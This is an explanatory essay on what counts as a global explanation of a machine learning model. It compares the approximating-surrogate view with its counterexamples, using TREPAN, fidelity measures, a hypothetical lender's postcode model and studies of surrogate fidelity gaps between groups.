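# What a definition of global explanation for machine learning models should require

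## What a global explanation is supposed to explain

A machine learning model is a computer program whose rules developers derive from past examples instead of writing by hand. Such models score credit applications, sort medical images and estimate insurance risks, and many are too complex for anyone to follow. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to make them understandable. Some of its methods explain a single output, such as one refused loan. Others try to explain the model as a whole, and their results are called global explanations. Researchers use the term for rule lists, decision trees and rankings of variables, but they disagree about what makes any of these an explanation. Much of the disagreement starts with what is to be explained, which philosophers call the explanandum.

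### The model as a function

In mathematical terms a trained model is a function. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, describe it as a mapping from a feature space to a target space:

f : X → Y

A feature is a variable such as income, age or the brightness of one pixel. An input x is a list of values, one for each feature, and Y is the set of possible outputs, such as "grant" and "refuse". A learning algorithm is also a function, which takes a dataset of records with their correct answers and returns f. After training, f stays fixed, and using the model means computing f(x) for a new x.

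Guidotti and colleagues call a function a black box when people cannot understand the reasoning behind it and its output gives no clue to that reasoning. A two-line rule is also a function, but it is not a black box. Course slides from the University of Pisa for 2025/26 distinguish an observer who does not know the model's internals from one who knows them but cannot interpret them. COMPAS, a score that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending, is opaque because its vendor keeps it secret. A deep neural network with published weights is opaque because nobody can read millions of numbers as reasons. Disclosure would end the secrecy but would not make the network easier to understand. A full printout of its weights would be true and complete but would not help most people, which suggests that accuracy alone does not settle what an explanation is.

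### One output or the whole model

A local explanation shows why a model gave one particular output, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across its inputs. Guidotti and colleagues use a more demanding definition, in which a global explanation lets someone follow the entire reasoning leading to all the possible outcomes.

In one case they retell, a classifier built to tell wolves from huskies turned out to rely solely on snow in the background. "The classifier labelled this photograph 'wolf' because there is snow behind the animal" is a local explanation. "The classifier returns 'wolf' whenever there is snow in the background" is a global one. Only the local explanation could be true of a classifier that relied on snow in this photograph and on the shape of the ears in the next.

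Engineers also distinguish local from global explanations, but they define them somewhat differently. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) say that a local explanation shows why one design condition leads to a particular predicted drag or stress, while a global one identifies the features with the most influence across the entire dataset. They add that researchers can average most kinds of local explanation to describe general behaviour. A ranking of features obtained this way contains much less than the entire reasoning that Guidotti and colleagues had in mind, but both are called "global".

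The standard philosophical accounts of explanation don't supply a ready-made definition of global explanation. Páez points out in *Axe the X in XAI* that most of them deal with individual facts or events, such as why a window broke or why a patient fell ill. They fit local explanation fairly well, but a whole model admits infinitely many input-output pairs, and Páez likens it to a law of nature. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, whose 1948 paper opened the modern debate, admitted that they had no solution for the explanation of laws, and Páez thinks the situation is no better today.

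### Four candidates for the explanandum

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, describes machine learning as a chain of parts. Researchers sample a dataset from a system in the world. A function approximates the relation they find in the dataset, a model computes that function, and an optimization procedure adjusts the model during training. Separating the function from the model matters because the function is only the model's input-output profile, and two models that work quite differently inside can share the same profile.

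People who ask for a global explanation have had at least four different things in view.

**The function over all possible inputs.** According to Páez, global methods are meant to explain the entire model, and more specifically the non-linear function that the trained model performs. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) is about the trade-offs between modelling a black box's behaviour "everywhere" and modelling it in one region. An explanation of the whole function has the advantage of covering any input someone might feed in, but that includes a great many inputs that nobody cares about. Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static, and Guidotti and colleagues report that researchers have produced unrecognizable images which neural networks classify with 99.99% confidence. The explanation would have to account for those images as well.

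**The behaviour on inputs the model receives in practice.** *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) ties the word "global" to the whole training data, and Palar and colleagues also refer to a dataset. This excludes the static, which a network in normal operation will almost never receive. But the training data may differ from later inputs, which raises the question of which inputs count. Guidotti and colleagues repeat a well-known story, possibly a legend, about a military classifier for enemy and friendly tanks. It did very well on the test photographs but badly in the field, because all the enemy tanks had been photographed under overcast skies and the friendly ones in sunshine. The explanations "it goes by the tank" and "it goes by the weather" describe the outputs on the collected photographs about equally well, but one can distinguish them using pictures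 from outside the collection.

A global explanation can be meant to explain the internal steps that compute the model's function. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes an explanation that yields the same outputs as the model from one that also matches its internal mechanism step by step, and only the second is meant to explain those steps.

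A global explanation can aim to explain the real-world phenomenon behind the data. A doctor may want to know what the model has learned about a disease, and an engineer may care about drag but not about the program that predicts it. Räz calls this understanding *with* a model, as opposed to understanding *of* a model.

A global explanation should explain the model rather than the phenomenon being modelled, because claims about the two depend on different facts. "Snow in the background makes the difference" is true of the classifier and false of wolves. If a global explanation also had to be true of wolves, a correct report of the classifier's mistake would count as a mistaken explanation. Scientists often build a model to learn about the phenomenon, but for that they need to know both what the model does and how well that matches the world. A global explanation can provide the first, but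 the second requires evidence from outside the model.

### How the choice shapes the dispute

That leaves three candidates, all of them about the model, and an explanation can account for one well and another badly. Suppose a short list of rules reproduces every output of a network on last year's inputs. The rules describe how the network behaved on those inputs. They are also a promising guess about how it behaves on all possible inputs, but they may not explain any of its internal steps.

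*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives this dependence a mathematical form. It treats an explanation as a simpler description that answers a chosen collection of causal questions about a system, such as what would happen to the output if someone set a certain variable to a certain value. A probability distribution μ says how much weight each question carries. The risk of an explanation e is then its expected error over the questions, which one can write as

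R(e) = E<sub>q∼μ</sub>[ d(e(q), a(q)) ]

where e(q) is the answer that the explanation gives to question q, a(q) is the true answer, and d measures the distance between them. If μ spreads its weight over every possible input, a low risk means success in explaining the function. If the weight lies on inputs like those of last year, a low risk means success in explaining actual behaviour. With the weight on questions about a network's inner variables, the internal steps become the target. Two researchers with different μ can give the same rule list opposite grades while they agree on every fact about the model. Nothing in the mathematics tells them which μ to choose.

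Räz adds that the explanans, which does the explaining, need not belong to the same part of the chain as the explanandum. People affected by a model's decisions are often said to have no interest in its inner workings, and they may indeed not want those workings explained. An explanation of the outputs could still draw on facts about the workings or the training, and tell them something that feeding in inputs would never reveal. An argument that internal facts are useful for a global explanation therefore does not establish that they are what it explains.

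### An old complaint, and whether it still holds

At the end of their survey, Guidotti and colleagues complained that "there is no agreement on what an explanation is". Some works offered a set of rules, some a decision tree, and others a prototype, a typical example that stands for a group of similar cases. Guidotti and colleagues also noticed that the machine learning community mostly described how black boxes work, while the data mining community was more interested in explaining decisions, even without those details. In the terms above, the two communities had different explananda, so it is unsurprising that their explanations differed.

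In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) still find "no consensus" on the same question. They collected 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) in 2023 and 2024 and had a language model answer 20 fixed questions about each. They report that 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 11% contained any formal definition of what explainability should achieve. These figures are rough, because the researchers checked only 25 of the language model's answers by hand and disagreed with 12% of them, a large error rate beside a finding of 11%. Even if the share of papers with definitions were double the reported figure, it would still be small. The count also measures how often definitions are missing, not whether researchers disagree, and it covers all explanation methods, with no separate figure for global ones.

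Zhong (2026) finds in *GFGE* that some authors distinguish "interpretability" from "explainability" and others use the words interchangeably. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews in which 10 of 15 participants from industry and academia tied explainability to a model's outputs, regardless of its internals, and 10 tied interpretability to the internals. The disagreement over the two words is, at least in part, about whether to explain a model's outputs or its internal steps.

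It is hard to see how anyone could check the quality of an explanation without some view of what it was supposed to achieve. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and 44% did not know how to check it. One may still doubt that the lack of an agreed definition needs repair, because about three quarters of the same group had found explanation methods moderately or significantly helpful, though people with good experiences may have been readier to respond. Räz also notes that philosophers have no universally accepted theory of scientific explanation, and he recommends living with several notions.

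### What a definition can do

A definition of global explanation can take one of two forms. The stricter form states necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary if every global explanation meets it, and a set of conditions is sufficient if everything that meets them all is a global explanation. Such a definition is easy to test because a single counterexample refutes it. The counterexample can be a global explanation that fails one of the conditions, or something that meets them all but is not a global explanation.

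The looser form sets a minimum requirement and treats anything beyond it as a matter of quality. Similarly, a street map of a town must show that town, but it can omit the footpaths and still be a map of it, though a poor one for walkers. Moshkovitz and colleagues lean towards this form. They hold that an explanation must in most cases be consistent with the model, or with the particular behaviour it targets, and that the need for other properties, such as completeness and robustness, depends on the use.

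A definition can treat a property as an entry condition or as a grade, and the choice determines whether an objection disqualifies an explanation or only lowers its rank. Guidotti and colleagues list soundness, completeness, compactness and comprehensibility as properties that an explanation might have to guarantee. If completeness is an entry condition, hardly anything would qualify as an explanation of a large network except a copy of the network. If it is a grade, partial explanations can still qualify, and those that cover more behaviour are better, other things equal. But a grading scheme with a low minimum lets in almost anything. "The model refuses some applicants and accepts others" is true and concerns the whole model, but it is worthless. A definition has to exclude that sentence, or at least explain why it ranks so low.

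### A lender's model

Suppose, as a test case for the proposals, that a lender runs a model on 1,000 loan applicants. Each applicant's file records their postcode and whether they have defaulted on an earlier loan. The model returns "refuse" for every applicant whose postcode is on a certain list and "accept" for everyone else. The loan officers see the files and the decisions but not the rule.

Of the 1,000 applicants, 500 live in listed postcodes. Earlier default and listed postcode mostly go together, since 475 applicants have both and 475 have neither. Of the remaining 50, 25 live in a listed postcode and have never defaulted, and 25 have defaulted and live elsewhere.

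| | Earlier default | No earlier default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed postcode (refused) | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Other postcode (accepted) | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

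## The view that a global explanation is an approximating surrogate model

A common view holds that a global explanation is a surrogate, meaning a second, simpler model that gives nearly the same outputs as the original. A hospital that cannot understand how its neural network reaches its outputs could fit a short decision tree to those outputs and let the doctors read the tree. Many researchers treat fitting a surrogate simply as a useful technique. It becomes a definition when someone claims that being a global explanation consists in being such a surrogate.

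### The definition and its formula

In 2024 Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, described global explanations as based on lighter versions of the original model, which developers train to mimic its behaviour. Given a model f, the goal is a simpler model M such that

M(x) ≈ f(x)

Guidotti and colleagues similarly call an explanation a proxy for the decision maker that is both accurate and comprehensible to people. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) state the view most bluntly in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, writing that "a better approximation of f is a better interpretation of f", even if the model f itself performs poorly.

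Stated strictly, the view is that something is a global explanation of f if and only if it is a model that people can follow and its outputs approximate those of f across the inputs. None of these researchers defends exactly this definition. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez says that global methods "generally" use surrogates and mentions other methods that use typical examples from the data. But the strict version is easier to test, and it states an assumption common to many papers.

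The definition requires approximation rather than equality because a model short enough to read will normally miss some of the original's behavior. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist whom Páez quotes, goes further and argues that an explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. This is a little too strong, since a short program can compute exactly the same function as a long one. But there is usually no reason to expect such a program for a large neural network.

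To build a surrogate, a developer chooses a class G of interpretable models, such as decision trees of a certain depth, and looks for the member of G that solves

g* = argmin<sub>g∈G</sub> { E<sub>x∼D</sub>[ L(f(x), g(x)) ] + λ Ω(g) }

Here D is a probability distribution over inputs, and L measures the disagreement between two outputs. For a classifier, L can be 0 when the outputs are the same and 1 when they differ, which makes the first term the expected share of inputs on which they differ. Ω(g) measures the complexity of g, for example by its number of nodes, and λ sets the weight given to complexity.

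Suppose a tree with 15 nodes disagrees with f on 6% of inputs and a tree with 60 nodes disagrees on 4%. If λ, the penalty per node, is 0.001, the totals are 0.075 and 0.100, so the small tree has the lower total. If λ is 0.0001, the totals are 0.0615 and 0.046, and the large tree has the lower total. The formula does not fix λ, so the developer has to judge how much complexity the readers can cope with.

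In *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, Burkart and Huber leave out the penalty and control complexity only through the choice of G. They also replace the expectation with an average over a set of inputs. In their version, global and local surrogates differ only in this set. It is the training data, or a sample that represents the model's inputs well enough, for a global surrogate and the neighbourhood of a single input for a local one.

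### How researchers measure fidelity

Fidelity is the degree to which a surrogate's outputs agree with the model's on a stated set of inputs. For classifiers the usual measure is the share of agreement:

fidelity = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> 1[ g(x<sub>i</sub>) = f(x<sub>i</sub>) ]

The term in the sum is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they differ. Developers normally compute the sum on inputs not used to fit the surrogate, because a tree can fit random quirks in its training data.

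The share of agreement can be misleading when one output is much more common than the other. If a model refuses 5% of applicants, a surrogate that accepts everybody agrees with it 95% of the time. For problems with two classes, Bastani and colleagues use the F1 score instead. Here, F1 would be twice the number of applicants refused by both the model and the surrogate, divided by the number the model refuses plus the number the surrogate refuses, so the surrogate that accepts everybody would score 0.

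If the outputs are numbers, such as prices or risk scores, a common measure is R squared:

R² = 1 − Σ<sub>i</sub> ( g(x<sub>i</sub>) − f(x<sub>i</sub>) )² / Σ<sub>i</sub> ( f(x<sub>i</sub>) − f̄ )²

where f̄ is the average output of f. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always returns f̄ scores 0. Say a model gives four people the scores 10, 20, 30 and 40, and its surrogate gives them 12, 18, 33 and 37. The squared differences between the two models add up to 26, and the squared differences between the model's scores and their average of 25 add up to 500. R² is therefore 1 − 26/500, or about 0.95.

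Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the original model, while accuracy measures how closely a model's outputs match the correct answers. Correcting the original model's mistakes therefore raises a surrogate's accuracy but lowers its fidelity.

### TREPAN

The idea dates back to at least 1996, when Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, set out to produce a description that people could understand and that classified inputs the same way as a trained neural network. Their algorithm, TREPAN, grows a decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions about the features. The answers lead each input from the top of the tree to a leaf with a class label. TREPAN needs the training data and the ability to run the network, but it doesn't use the network's architecture or weights.

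1. It runs the network on every training example and labels the example with the network's output. The tree starts as a single leaf.
2. It scores each leaf n that could still grow by reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)) and expands the leaf with the highest score. Reach is the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the estimated share of those inputs on which the tree and the network agree.
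3. It generates additional inputs for that leaf. It draws a random value for each feature from the feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the answers that lead to the leaf, and runs the network on the result. In the experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 examples before it chose a question.
4. It finds the single question that best separates the network's classes and tries to improve it by building an "m-of-n" test. One such test might be "at least two of these three: chest pain, high blood pressure, age over 60".
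5. It adds a branch for each answer. If further runs of the network indicate that almost all inputs on a branch belong to one class, that branch ends in a permanent leaf.
6. It repeats the process from step 2 until no leaf needs expanding or the tree reaches its size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

The score in step 2 estimates how much of the total disagreement comes from each leaf. A leaf that receives 40% of the inputs and agrees with the network on 90% of them contributes 4 percentage points of disagreement. One that receives 10% and agrees on half of them contributes 5 points, so TREPAN expands it first. TREPAN therefore reduces the expected disagreement in the formula above one leaf at a time, using the size limit in place of the complexity penalty.

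Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four datasets and compared it with C4.5, a standard program that learns a tree directly from the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in TREPAN tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
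| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

On the promoter data, where the task is to recognise the stretches of DNA where gene copying begins, the tree's answers were correct slightly more often than they matched the network's. On the protein-coding data, C4.5 used 155 questions on average and TREPAN used 10, although TREPAN's were longer.

These are good results for such small trees, but the networks were also small, with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units. Craven and Shavlik measured comprehensibility by counting the questions and symbols in a tree, and did not test whether anyone understood it. TREPAN draws the features separately, so some of its generated inputs may combine values that rarely occur together, and it fits the tree partly to the network's behaviour on those inputs.

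### A tree for diabetes risk

Two decades later, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, used a similar approach. They fit a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the training data and drew new inputs from it, which preserves some of the links between features. They proved that, given enough draws, their tree will almost always agree with the tree the same procedure would grow if it knew the probabilities exactly. The theorem does not establish how closely either tree approximates f.

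Bastani and colleagues' main example is a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. It labelled patients as at high or low risk of diabetes from 384 features covering diagnoses, medication and demographic details. The forest predicted the true outcomes poorly, with an F1 score of 0.24, but the aim was to explain the forest, not diabetes. They extracted a 31-node decision tree from the forest.

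They plotted this tree's fidelity without giving a number, but they also compared the tree with the forest using questions written for a user study. The five questions included whether the model classifies a certain group of patients as high risk and which smokers would lower their risk by quitting. For four of them, they could compute the answer from the forest itself. The tree's answers matched on all four, and those of a competing surrogate, a rule list, matched on three. Four questions are very few, but they test what a reader would conclude from the surrogate, which an overall fidelity score does not measure.

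Bastani and colleagues do report figures for smaller public datasets. Across eight pairings of a classification dataset with a random forest or a neural network, their trees scored between 0.84 and 0.997 for agreement with the model, and in every case beat a tree that a standard algorithm had fitted to the model's outputs on the training data. Their results also show that a tree can predict better than the model without matching it closely. A neural network that predicted students' grades had a mean squared error of 6.60, while the tree extracted from it had an error of 5.07. The mean squared difference between the tree and the network was 4.27. If the aim is to explain the network, the tree's better predictions are no advantage, and its difference from the network is a defect.

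Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the diabetes tree assigned a low risk to those with any of several apparently irrelevant diagnoses, including a fungal infection of the nails. A physician who examined the tree suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor in the past year and might have received advice on preventing diabetes. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that both the forest and the data contained the pattern. A ranking of the forest's features would not have revealed it, since none of these diagnoses was among the 40 most influential. A clinic relying on the forest might stop preventive care for people who needed it.

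In the user study, 46 people answered questions about the tree and the rule list and did significantly better with the tree, although it was much larger. On one question that required them to follow the conditions in order, 91% were correct with the tree and 65% with the rule list. The instructions assumed some familiarity with decision trees, so the result may not hold for patients or loan applicants.

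### Surrogate extraction since 2024

Recent methods still run the model, collect its outputs and fit a simpler surrogate to them. Much of what has changed is the form of the surrogate and what users can do with it.

Visani, Stanzione and Garreau (2024), in *GLEAMS*, replace the single label at each leaf with a linear formula. Their algorithm spreads sample points evenly over the input space and divides it into rectangular regions until a linear model fits the black box in each region with an R² above 0.95, or until too few points remain. A user can read one region's formula as a local explanation or average the feature weights over all regions for a global ranking. The method handles only continuous features, and in the experiments it did worse on datasets with more of them.

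*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) lets users query an existing decision tree, which may be the model itself or a surrogate for one. The program translates each path through the tree into linear constraints, to which users can add their own. In the paper's simplest example, a tree classifies a cup of water as liquid if the room temperature plus the warmth from a heater lies between 0 and 100 degrees. Most older tools would need both values first, but here a user can state only that the room is at −10 degrees and learn that the water is liquid if the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees.

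REASONX works on tabular data. State and colleagues say that it can explain an arbitrary black box only if the surrogate has high fidelity. They also define fidelity for each leaf of the surrogate tree, as the estimated probability that the black box gives the leaf's output for inputs that reach that leaf. This is more informative than an overall figure, because a tree with 95% fidelity overall might agree with the black box on nearly everyone in one group and on barely half of another.

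### The argument for the definition

The case for identifying global explanations with surrogates has three premises.

1. What a global explanation has to explain is the model's input-output function.
2. To understand a function is to be able to predict its outputs and use it.
3. A simple model that agrees closely with the function gives people that ability.

If all three are true, a good surrogate gives people an understanding of the thing that needed explaining. It counts as an explanation only with the further premise that anything providing such understanding is an explanation. Páez would dispute that premise, because he thinks surrogates provide understanding without meeting the philosophical standards for explanation. The argument also supports only the claim that good surrogates are global explanations. It doesn't rule out other ways of acquiring the same ability, so the claim that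 every global explanation is a surrogate needs a separate defence.

On this view, a global explanation explains a model's function, meaning how it maps inputs to outputs. People encounter a model through its outputs, and two models with the same function will treat every loan applicant identically, whatever happens inside them. Explaining the function also requires no access to the internals, so an outsider can explain a vendor's secret model if the vendor lets people run it. Páez places surrogates at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns what a system computes, not the steps or hardware it uses.

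Many different sets of weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer together with their connections leaves every output the same. Páez mentions this interchangeability in an argument that nobody can verify which parameters produced an output. A defender of surrogates can use it to argue that differences in the weights are often irrelevant to what people want explained. This is persuasive for an applicant, but less so for an engineer who has to repair the model. Even Bastani and colleagues say they aim to interpret the model's "overall reasoning process", although their method has access only to outputs. If they mean the phrase literally, they want to explain something other than the function.

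**Understanding as the ability to predict and use.** Teachers judge whether a pupil understands multiplication mainly by setting her new problems, rather than by whether she feels she understands it. Páez similarly measures understanding of a model by people's ability to use it and draw inferences about it. The advantage of this premise is that researchers can test it, as they do with the questions in the diabetes study.

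One objection is that a clerk who looks up each output in an enormous printed table can predict the function perfectly but seems to understand very little. A defender can reply that the ability to predict has to come from something a person can grasp and apply to new cases, which is why the formula restricts g to interpretable models. This reply is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the word "interpretable", which the mathematics does not define.

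**What a close and simple model provides.** For prediction, the third premise follows mostly from arithmetic. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the model on 95% of inputs and a reader applies the surrogate correctly on 90%. She can mispredict the model only where the surrogate disagrees with it or where she misapplies the surrogate, which together make up at most 15% of inputs. She will therefore predict the model correctly at least 85% of the time. This guarantee holds for inputs from the distribution on which the developer measured fidelity, and it doesn't cover whether she can also tell what would happen if someone changed a feature.

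The evidence on inferences beyond prediction is mixed. Bastani and colleagues trained ten random forests on different splits of the student data, with gender among the features, and extracted a tree from each. Gender appeared in seven of the ten trees. For those seven, the forest's average predictions for male and female students differed by 0.49 grade points out of 20, compared with 0.25 for the other three. Gender therefore appeared in the trees from the forests with the larger gaps. But someone who read one of the other three trees and concluded that the forest treated both groups alike would have missed a gap of up to 0.32 points.

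### Whether surrogates serve users better than local methods

Páez also defends global surrogates by comparing them with their main rivals, local methods. Two of the best known are LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, and SHAP, which divides the credit for one output among the features. He cites experiments in which researchers manipulated both. In other experiments, adding a constant to all the input data changed the explanations that several methods produced, even though it did not affect the model's performance. Images that looked the same to people and received the same label also got very different explanations.

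Páez finds other local methods too vague. A heatmap of a chest X-ray can highlight the region that mattered most to a pneumonia diagnosis, but that region may contain both relevant and irrelevant details. The doctor has to guess which details counted, and may just see what she already believed confirmed. Another kind of local explanation describes a similar case with a different outcome, but there is no principled way to choose a measure of similarity. A short rule list for the whole model avoids these problems. According to Páez, it can give people a basic grasp of what the model can and cannot do, and so help them decide how far to trust it.

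Surrogates, like local methods, can be unstable. Páez acknowledges that decision trees are very sensitive to small changes in the training data, and that a different question near the top of a tree alters everything below it. He adds that many easily understood surrogates are less accurate than the original model, and that only user studies can settle when a tree has become too large to help. Because of the weaknesses of local methods, he recommends at least combining them with global ones, which is a more modest conclusion than that surrogates should replace them. The usefulness of surrogates also does not show that a global explanation is a surrogate.

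### A surrogate for the lender's model

The lender's model from the previous section refuses everyone with a listed postcode and accepts everyone else. Suppose an analyst builds a surrogate of this model for the loan officers and leaves postcode out of the data, perhaps because hundreds of codes are awkward to fit into a short rule. Selecting features in this way is not unusual. Páez notes that an expert must choose which features to include to keep a linear surrogate manageable.

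The surrogate can now use only one feature, whether the applicant has defaulted before, which leaves four possible rules. "Refuse everyone" and "accept everyone" each agree with the model on 500 of the 1,000 applicants. "Refuse if there was no earlier default" agrees on 50. "Refuse if there was an earlier default" agrees on 950, made up of the 475 defaulters the model refuses and the 475 non-defaulters it accepts. An algorithm that minimises disagreement will select this last rule.

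The rule's fidelity is 95%. The F1 score for refusals is also 0.95, since each model refuses 500 applicants and 475 of these are refused by both. With refusal coded as 1 and acceptance as 0, R² is only 0.80, because the 50 disagreements make it 1 − 50/250. However, the usual measure for a classifier is the share of agreement, and on that measure the rule does better than three of the four TREPAN results.

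The rule is also very simple, and a loan officer who learns it can predict 95 of every 100 decisions without running the model. By the surrogate definition, "refuse if there was an earlier default" is therefore an excellent global explanation of the model, even though the model does not use earlier defaults.

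## Whether close approximation is enough

A defender of the surrogate definition could reject the rule about earlier defaults because its fidelity is only 95%. A stricter test of whether close approximation is enough needs cases where fidelity is perfect or nearly perfect, but people would still not feel they had received an explanation.

### A copy of the model

An exact copy of a neural network agrees with the original on every input, but anyone who cannot understand the original cannot understand the copy either. Distillation is a less extreme example. Developers train a small network on the outputs of a large one, usually to save computing costs, but a network with one million weights instead of a hundred million is still far too big to read.

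Engineers routinely use opaque approximations. Palar and colleagues use "surrogate" for a fast model that imitates a slow physical simulation, and distinguish it from the simplified stand-ins of explainable AI. They regard these fast models as black boxes and survey methods for explaining them. If close approximation were enough to explain a model, the fast model would already explain the simulation, even though it is opaque.

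The defender can reply that the definition also requires a model that people can follow. This requirement excludes opaque copies. It also correctly allows a copy of a simple model, such as the lender's own rule "refuse if the postcode is on the list", which is easy to follow and explains the model well. But a defender who gives this reply concedes that approximation is not sufficient by itself. Bastani and colleagues' claim that a better approximation is a better interpretation can then hold only among models that people can already read.

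### A table of every output

Suppose a model has 20 yes/no features, so a table can list all 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 possible inputs with their outputs. The table's fidelity is 100% on any set of inputs, and every row is easy to read. It also covers hypothetical changes. To find out what the model would return if an applicant had no earlier default, a reader can look up the row that differs only in that entry. But reading the whole table at one row per second would take about twelve days, and the reader would probably finish without noticing any pattern. With 30 features, the table would have over a billion rows.

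The defender can point to the complexity penalty. If each row adds 0.001, the table's penalty is about 1,049, while the share of disagreement cannot exceed 1. Even a surrogate that refuses everybody would have a better total.

The penalty does exclude the big table, but it doesn't settle how big is too big. A table for three features has eight rows and may be the clearest account of a model that anyone could give. Some functions also have no short description at all. There are 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> ways to fill in the output column, and fewer than 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> descriptions shorter than a million bits, so an exact description of almost any of these functions needs nearly as much space as the table. Trained models are far from random, so this may rarely matter in practice. When it does, the defender has to say that the model has no global explanation, only a complete record of its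 behaviour. That seems an acceptable result. (A table can also fail because its variables are too fine-grained, such as one per pixel, but that is a different fault.)

### The robin rule

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, define an explanation as a rule that predicts how a black box responds to certain inputs. Their example is a classifier f that returns +1 if it detects a robin in a picture. The rule is

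f(x) = +1 ⇔ x ∈ X<sub>c</sub>

where X<sub>c</sub> is the set of all robin pictures. They measure the rule's quality by the expected share of pictures for which it fails, which is 1 minus its fidelity.

As Fong and Vedaldi point out, this share is the classifier's error rate. If a classifier is right about 97% of pictures, the rule has a fidelity of 97%. The same rule is therefore a high-fidelity explanation of every accurate robin classifier, before anybody has examined the classifier. One network might respond to the red breast and another to the garden behind the bird, but the rule would fit both equally well. The obvious objection is that the rule states what the classifier does but not why, since it doesn't mention what in a picture leads the classifier to return "robin".

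A simplicity condition would not exclude the rule, which is a single line and which Fong and Vedaldi count as interpretable. They admit that it is "not very insightful" unless the reader doesn't know what the classifier is for.

They add that an explanation should be informative as well as simple. Their example is the rule that rotating a picture by up to θ degrees doesn't change the output. This is trivially true at θ = 0, so they prefer the largest angle for which it holds. But if informativeness means ruling out more possible outputs, the robin rule is already very informative, because it fixes an output for every picture.

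A better reply is to require that the surrogate use the model's own input features. People apply the robin rule by sight, and nobody can write down how they see as a formula over pixels, so the rule in effect replaces one opaque classifier with another. But the requirement would also exclude "the classifier returns 'wolf' whenever there is snow in the background", since snow is not an input feature either. The defender needs a reason other than fidelity or brevity to accept "snow" and reject "robin".

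The defender could also accept the objection but deny that it matters. Fong and Vedaldi say that they mainly address what a model has learned to do, not its internal mechanism. If only the function needs explaining, perhaps the explanation doesn't have to say why the model behaves as it does. But the robin rule leaves out facts about the function too. Suppose a photograph is edited to make the robin's breast grey. People may still recognise a robin, but the classifier may not. The rule could fail for every picture of this kind and lose almost no fidelity, because hardly any of the photographs used to measure fidelity are like this.

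### How fidelity depends on the inputs

Fidelity is an average over a distribution of inputs, so two fixed models can agree closely on one distribution but not on another. The lender's surrogate gives the wrong output for everyone who has an earlier default or a listed postcode but not both. These people were 5% of the original 1,000 applicants. If the lender expands into a region where they make up 40% of applicants, fidelity there falls from 95% to 60%.

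Publishing a surrogate can have the same effect. Suppose the lender announces that it refuses people with an earlier default, and this encourages 200 more people with clean records and listed postcodes to apply. The model refuses all 200, but the surrogate accepts them. The surrogate now matches the model on 950 of 1,200 decisions, or 79%.

*Faithful to What?* (2025) describes a linear surrogate fitted to imitate a neural network that predicts California house prices. The surrogate's fidelity was stable on ordinary test data and on the 10% of homes in the highest-income areas, but fell to 0.289 on the 10% in the lowest-income areas, where the network's behaviour was strongly non-linear. Someone who read the linear formula as an account of the whole network would be badly misled about its predictions for those areas.

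Researchers can also measure fidelity on shifted data, as *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) does for several kinds of black box. This helps with the shifts they think to test. A stricter option is to require the surrogate to be close to the model on every possible input. That can work for numerical outputs, where a surrogate might stay within five points of the model everywhere. But two class labels are either the same or different, so a surrogate for a classifier would have to match it exactly on every input.

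### Failures hidden by the average

Even on a fixed distribution, a high average can conceal a group for which the surrogate is useless. If overall fidelity is 95% and a group makes up a share w of the inputs, the group's own fidelity can be as low as

1 − 0.05/w

or zero when w is 5% or less. A group of half the inputs must have a fidelity of at least 90%, but for a group of one tenth the minimum is 50%.

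The lender's surrogate has the lowest possible fidelity, 0%, for the 50 applicants whose default record and postcode differ. Any imperfect surrogate has 0% fidelity on the set of inputs it gets wrong, but this group matters because anyone could describe it without running the surrogate. It includes the 25 applicants with clean records whom the model refuses, and they might well be the ones who most want an explanation.

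Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured such gaps between groups defined by sex or race. On each of four datasets, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network as black boxes. They then fitted two kinds of global surrogate to each black box: a sparse decision tree and a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. They used half of each dataset to train the black box, 30% to fit the surrogate, 10% to tune it and 10% for testing. They repeated the experiment five times.

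| Prediction | People in dataset | Groups | Largest shortfall of worst group from average | Largest mean gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | 2 (sex) | 1.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Law student passes the bar exam | 20,427 | 5 (race) | 13.5 points | 7.4 points |
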